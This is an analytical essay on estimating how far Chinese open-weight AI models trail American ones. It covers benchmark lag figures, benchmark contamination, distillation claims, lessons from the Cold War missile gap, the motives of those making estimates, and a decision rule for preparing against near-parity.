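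The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. The article used another Artificial Analysis index and counted back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Counting from 23 October, when Moonshot unveiled the model according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026), gives a lag of only 52 days. An analyst comparing two estimates should check that both count from the same kind of date.

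Short-term trends are also unreliable. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line on one index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. But Raschka still measured a lag of three months that day.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 2.2 months |
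| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |

None of these estimates comes from running a model as new as K3.1 Pro on held-out tests like CAISI's. If the indices that include public benchmarks still overrate Chinese models, as they did in the spring, K3.1 Pro is more than three months behind.

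### Misleading scores without deception

A benchmark score can mislead even when no one intends it to. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 noted that Kimi K3's benchmark results, taken at face value, put it level with American models one to seven weeks older, but then questioned those results. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks in a way that made it worse at other things. He offered this as an impression rather than a finding, and he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

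Even if Clark is right, that does not imply deception. Companies everywhere advertise the tests they do best on. Developers also train models on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks, partly because those tasks are easy to grade. Test questions also get into training data by accident.

The way testers run a model can also make it look better or worse than it is. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, so a tester who did not know about the prompt would have underestimated the model. Testers often use outside hosting companies to run open-weight models on private questions, and these companies sometimes run the models badly, which may explain part of the larger lag on private benchmarks. UK AISI said that its set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly.

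A model that does much better on public tests than on private ones may have trained on the public questions, or the public tests may be too easy to show the gap between models. A tester can check by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty. If the model scores much lower on them, it probably memorised answers, though the developer may not have intended it. Better evidence of deception would be proof that a developer published scores from a different model than the one it released, or knowingly trained on the test and hid it.

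Whatever the developer's motive, the way to correct the capability estimate is to give more weight to questions the model has not seen. The motive does affect how far to trust the developer's next claim.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The House chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

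The accusers all have something to gain. Anthropic may be losing customers to cheaper Chinese models or fear losing them, Kratsios serves a government that wants to stay ahead of China, and the chairmen want to penalise distillation and promote American alternatives. The charge may still be true, and Anthropic is well placed to know because it can see who uses its service. But Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* points out that Anthropic accused three companies, not all of China's developers.

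Moonshot replied that K3's improvement came mainly from its own new designs. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) adds, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. Neither point rules out distillation, because a company can design its own model and still train it on another's outputs, and Moonshot could have collected those outputs before the defences were tightened.

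The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did well on general tests but badly on cyber ones. Claude refuses advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would have few examples of hacking to learn from. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into cyber skills, which would produce the same result. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was six months behind overall but only four in cyber. If Z.ai also distilled American models, as some of the accusers believe, the lack of hacking examples did not hold it back much.

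How much distillation helps is also disputed. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that the strongest models are too expensive to use as teachers throughout training, and that using them this way would not help much anyway. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from leading models are a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

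If K3 can break into a network, it is no less of a threat for having learned through distillation. But distillation would change the forecast, because a developer who depends on copying would fall further behind if the leader cut off access or kept its best models private. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore separates what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. Measuring the lag today cannot show how much each contributes. A better test would be whether the lag widens over the year or so after American companies block distillation, though tighter chip controls in the same period would make the result hard to interpret.

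### What public tests miss

Every lag in the table compares models that testers could use. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Chinese companies may have done so too. The real lag is the public lag plus the time the American developer kept its model private, minus the time the Chinese developer kept its model private. If the public lag is three months, and the American company waited four months to release its model while the Chinese company waited one, the real lag is six months. If the waiting times were reversed, the real lag would be zero.

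Analysts seldom know how long either country's developers wait before releasing a model. One American company, for example, deliberately limited access to Mythos Preview. Chinese companies may soon do more of this. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including some not yet released. If the authorities imposed such restrictions, Chinese models would appear to fall behind on public tests even if Chinese developers were progressing as fast as before.

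A developer can also remove a skill before release. Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). An analyst who tested only the public model would underestimate what Moonshot can build, even though limiting a dangerous skill and announcing it is not deception.

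## How to avoid both underestimating and inflating a rival

An analyst who cannot see a rival's best models has to make assumptions about them. American analysts did this with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and badly overestimated them for several years.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready within two or three years of getting their first ten, which meant between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

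The State Department's Office of the Historian has published later estimates of the Soviet missile force by US intelligence agencies. In February 1960 the agencies forecast 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 (*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*). In September 1961 they estimated that there were 10 to 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*), so the forecast had been roughly 6 to 20 times too high. Even 10 may have been too many. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war, recalled a figure of four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*.

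| Date and source of estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, Air Force | about 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | about 50 | 200 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The forecasts depended heavily on guesses about Soviet aims. For the February 1960 estimate, analysts calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases, then asked how many of those missiles the Soviets would choose to build. That August, the agencies conceded in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they had not positively identified any operational launch sites. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that dismissing such negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

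The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to a Moscow air show in July 1955, in a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the missile gap. American attachés at the show counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, and analysts were soon predicting a fleet of 500. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten planes past more than once, though Kaplan says nobody has confirmed this. Air Force analysts assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, but CIA economists noticed that the visible tail numbers ended only in the digits 0 to 4, which suggested batches of five and about half the output. After the bomber forecast collapsed, Kaplan writes, the Air Force kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Almost nobody had questioned the belief behind both forecasts, that the Soviets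 wanted, as soon as possible, a force able to destroy America's.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. But the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so the Soviets put it at only one operational site while they developed better missiles. Khrushchev's boast was believable because the test flight and Sputnik were real, but a successful test shows only that a country can build a missile, not how many it has built.

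His exaggeration suited several Americans. A large Soviet force justified a bigger budget for the Air Force. Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to be elected president in 1960, used it to attack President Eisenhower. One of Symington's informants, Thomas Lanphier, worked for Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and their estimates were the lowest. These interests help explain why the agencies disagreed, but not why all their estimates were too high. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its director still chose a forecast of 400 for mid-1963.

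Photographs largely settled the matter. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite took more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Finding few sites was now strong evidence that few existed, which it had not been when the agencies couldn't see most of the country. The analysts had not been inflating everything, since the same pictures supported their estimate of about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe.

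### When forecasts were too low

In two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*, Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist whose work had contributed to the alarm of the 1950s, compared American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviets went on to build. He argued that the forecasts of missile numbers had often been too low. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 operational ICBM launchers, according to the intelligence estimate *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*. The Air Force's 1960 forecast of 880 by mid-1964 was far too early, but the Soviets passed that number within the next eight years.

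Wohlstetter's finding is still disputed. In the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had argued with Wohlstetter, accuses Wohlstetter of picking the measure that suited him. Officials in the same period regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet progress in fitting them with multiple warheads. Gregory Jones, who had worked with Wohlstetter, replies that Wohlstetter was supplying facts for policy and did not call for higher spending.

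Analysts can count too few missiles and still overrate each one, so Warnke's objection is compatible with the finding about numbers. But it means that the record offers no single correction to apply to the next estimate. Analysts may have become too cautious after the embarrassment of 1961, just as those who had missed much of Iraq's weapons programme before 1991 overestimated it in 2002. Someone who now halves every estimate of Chinese AI because of the missile gap could overcorrect in the same way.

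### Three claims about Chinese AI

Public claims about Chinese AI have also erred in both directions.

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that China had in effect already won the AI contest. He was wrong about the leading models, since American ones are still ahead five years later on all the main measures of the gap. But he was also talking about where the two countries would stand in 15 to 20 years, and nobody can check that forecast until at least 2036.

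In "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" (*Foreign Affairs*, June 2023), Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Chinese models were weaker than many Americans feared, and that regulating American AI would not give China the lead. They were right that the United States was ahead, but Chinese models have since trailed by an average of only about seven months, so a reader who took the title literally would have underestimated China.

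In July 2026 Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that America's "commanding lead" was gone. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It had also overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general ranking by the testing company Arena, and cost 40 per cent less. Within a week, British and American government testers found that K3 was far worse than the best American models at cyberattacks.

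The cyber test showed that K3 had not caught up in everything. It could not refute the Arena results, which measured other skills, or show that K3 was a bad buy for a company that wanted a website, or reveal what Moonshot had yet to release. The Axios article was also more qualified than its headline. K3 had caught up with models that led "just weeks ago", and American companies were about to release better ones. By December, one index put Moonshot's next model about three months behind, so the lead remained, but on that measure it was small enough to make the report's alarm understandable.

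These three prominent claims are not a fair sample, so they cannot show which error is more common. They were also hard to score because words such as "won" and "illusion" have no agreed measure. A forecaster could instead predict that the best Chinese open-weight model will be less than three months behind on CAISI's tests in December 2027. That forecast is more useful because it could turn out to be plainly wrong.

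### Who gains from a high or low estimate

Many people who make claims about Chinese AI stand to gain if they are believed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists many Americans who have used the threat from China to get something. Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, warned about China and won large defence contracts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a safety-testing bill would help China take the lead.

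But the same group can often use either estimate:

| Who | What a high estimate can help them do | What a low estimate can help them do |
|---|---|---|
| American AI companies | Oppose regulation, ask for public money | Reassure investors and customers that they are ahead |
| Chip sellers | Argue that export controls have failed | Argue that sales to China are safe |
| Supporters of export controls | Call for tighter controls | Say that the controls are working |
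| Opponents of export controls | Say that the controls have backfired | Say that the controls are unnecessary |
| Chinese AI companies | Attract customers and investors | Avoid sanctions |
| Chinese officials | Show that American pressure has failed | Discourage further American restrictions |

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the short term but had also spurred China to build its own chip industry. Each side in the debate over controls can cite one of these effects, so an analyst cannot infer from someone's support for controls which way that person's estimate is likely to lean.

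When someone has a motive to exaggerate, their claim should change the estimate less, because they might make it whether or not it was true. But the motive is not evidence that the claim is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a Chinese company has a model as good as the American leaders' best. An American company that wants subsidies then says that the Chinese company has one. The analyst thinks the American company would say so 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. The probability rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or 39 per cent. Even if the American company would say so in every case, the probability would stay at 30 per cent rather than fall.

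In 1958 Lanphier told Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, that the Soviets had carried out far more ICBM tests than the six the CIA had counted. He had an obvious commercial interest in the claim, but the way to judge it was to check the radar and other records of the tests. Claims about open-weight models are easier to check than Khrushchev's were, but claims about unreleased models may not be. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a rival could easily fake an advance and lead others to waste money chasing it.

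### Is China racing to AGI?

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley assume that China is racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They may be mirror-imaging, that is, attributing to China a goal that several American companies have set themselves.

Chan testified that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. They want to use AI to improve factories, hospitals, schools and government services, and China's "AI Plus" programme aims to spread AI through the economy. Transformer reports that the programme does not mention AGI, and that the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards it. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as it would probably have to for a serious state project to build AGI.

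The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. Ignoring what they say would repeat the mistake American officials made about the BJP before India's nuclear tests in 1998. But reading their ambition as state policy would also be a mistake, because it would treat several companies and a government as a single planner. Some Chinese scientists also mean something different by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing research institute devoted to AGI, thinks it will need a body and doubts that larger language models will achieve it.

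In its annual threat assessment in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and judged that it aims to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030. The section on AI does not mention AGI, and its evidence of China's efforts is about adoption, talent, data and government funding. This is compatible with Chan's account. A reader who assumes that leading in AI means reaching AGI first would read into the assessment a race to AGI that the agencies did not describe.

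Leaving AGI out of a Chinese plan is easy, and the plan would probably read the same if China had a secret AGI project. Instructions to thousands of local officials to put AI into factories are harder to fake, because the officials will spend money carrying them out. Spending is also some evidence of a country's aims. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Chan thinks China's priorities partly reflect its shortage of chips and capital, so they could change if the shortage ended. Signs of a change would include the state taking over private data centres to train one model, or moving leading researchers into a single closed laboratory.

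Whether China is in a national race to AGI matters more for forecasts than for an estimate of what China can do now. Moonshot does not need such a race in order to build a model that is good at hacking.

Russia's strength seems to be in using AI in war. The 2025 American threat assessment focused mainly on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In 2024 the director of national intelligence said that Russia was also using AI for propaganda in Ukraine. The AI section of the 2026 assessment does not mention Russia. A drone can be dangerous without a leading language model, so an analyst who looked only at how far Russian models lag would miss most of these uses.

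### What each error costs

Overestimating a rival can start the race that people feared. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the missile gap hastened the arrival of large ICBM forces, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It makes a similar argument about the atomic bomb, which American scientists began work on because they feared Germany would get it first. But Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944, and the Soviets stole its secrets. The Bulletin says the scientists were right to start, given what they knew, but argues that better intelligence could have changed the decision.

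With AI, a false alarm could lead companies to cut safety testing to win a race that China's government is not running. It could also weaken people in China who want more caution. In 2025, the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan had made it much harder to argue for safety rules in China.

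Underestimating China could leave the United States open to attack. The U.S. Intelligence Community considers China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, business and infrastructure networks. If officials wrongly believed that Chinese models were a year behind at hacking, hospitals and power companies might delay security fixes that take months. Armies could be slow to prepare for an opponent that uses AI to choose targets. A government that feels safely ahead may also put off negotiating with its rival about AI until it has less to offer.

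In RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), Christopher Mouton warns against treating every Chinese advantage as a threat to national survival. American companies may lose sales if a Chinese model is better at designing websites, but the possible losses are much greater if it is better at breaking into power stations.

### When to prepare

Suppose a government must decide whether to prepare for near-parity, meaning that China's best models are less than three months behind. Let p be the probability of near-parity. If the government prepares and China is further behind, it pays F, the cost of a false alarm. If it does not prepare and China is that close, it pays M, the cost of a miss. Preparing therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not preparing has an expected cost of p × M. The government should prepare when the second is larger, which is when:

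p > F / (F + M)

If a miss would do four times as much harm as a false alarm, then F is 1, M is 4 and the threshold for preparing is 1/5, or 20 per cent. At a probability of 30 per cent, the expected harm is 0.7 from preparing and 1.2 from not preparing, so the government should prepare even though China is probably not that close.

The threshold depends on the preparation. Repairing known flaws in hospital networks is cheap and useful whatever the rival can do, so F might be 1 and M 9, which gives a threshold of 10 per cent. Skipping safety tests to release models sooner could be disastrous if the race was imaginary. If F were 12 and M were 4, the threshold would be 75 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but under them a government that thought near-parity 30 per cent likely should repair the networks and keep the safety tests.

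An analyst who worries about a miss should still report the honest probability and explain the possible damage separately. If an analyst thinks near-parity is 15 per cent likely but reports 30 per cent because a miss would be so damaging, an official with a threshold of 20 per cent will prepare. Preparing then has an expected loss of 0.85, compared with 0.6 for doing nothing. The official's threshold already accounts for the damage from a miss, so the analyst has counted it twice. Lowering the estimate to prevent a race also leads to worse decisions. If the true figure is 25 per cent and the analyst reports 10, the official does nothing, with an expected loss of 1 instead of 0.75. Other officials with different thresholds may use the same report, and no single exaggeration could suit them all.

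Sometimes the best choice is to find out more. At a probability of 25 per cent, a conclusive test before the government had to decide would be worth up to 0.75, because the government would then prepare only if it needed to. Real tests are less conclusive, but even the early Corona satellite pictures were worth far more than further argument about Soviet intentions.

The rule also assumes that preparing does not change what the rival does. A public crash programme to reach AGI might persuade China's government to start its own, so F should include the harm from provoking a Chinese programme. Repairing hospital networks does not give China a reason to start one.
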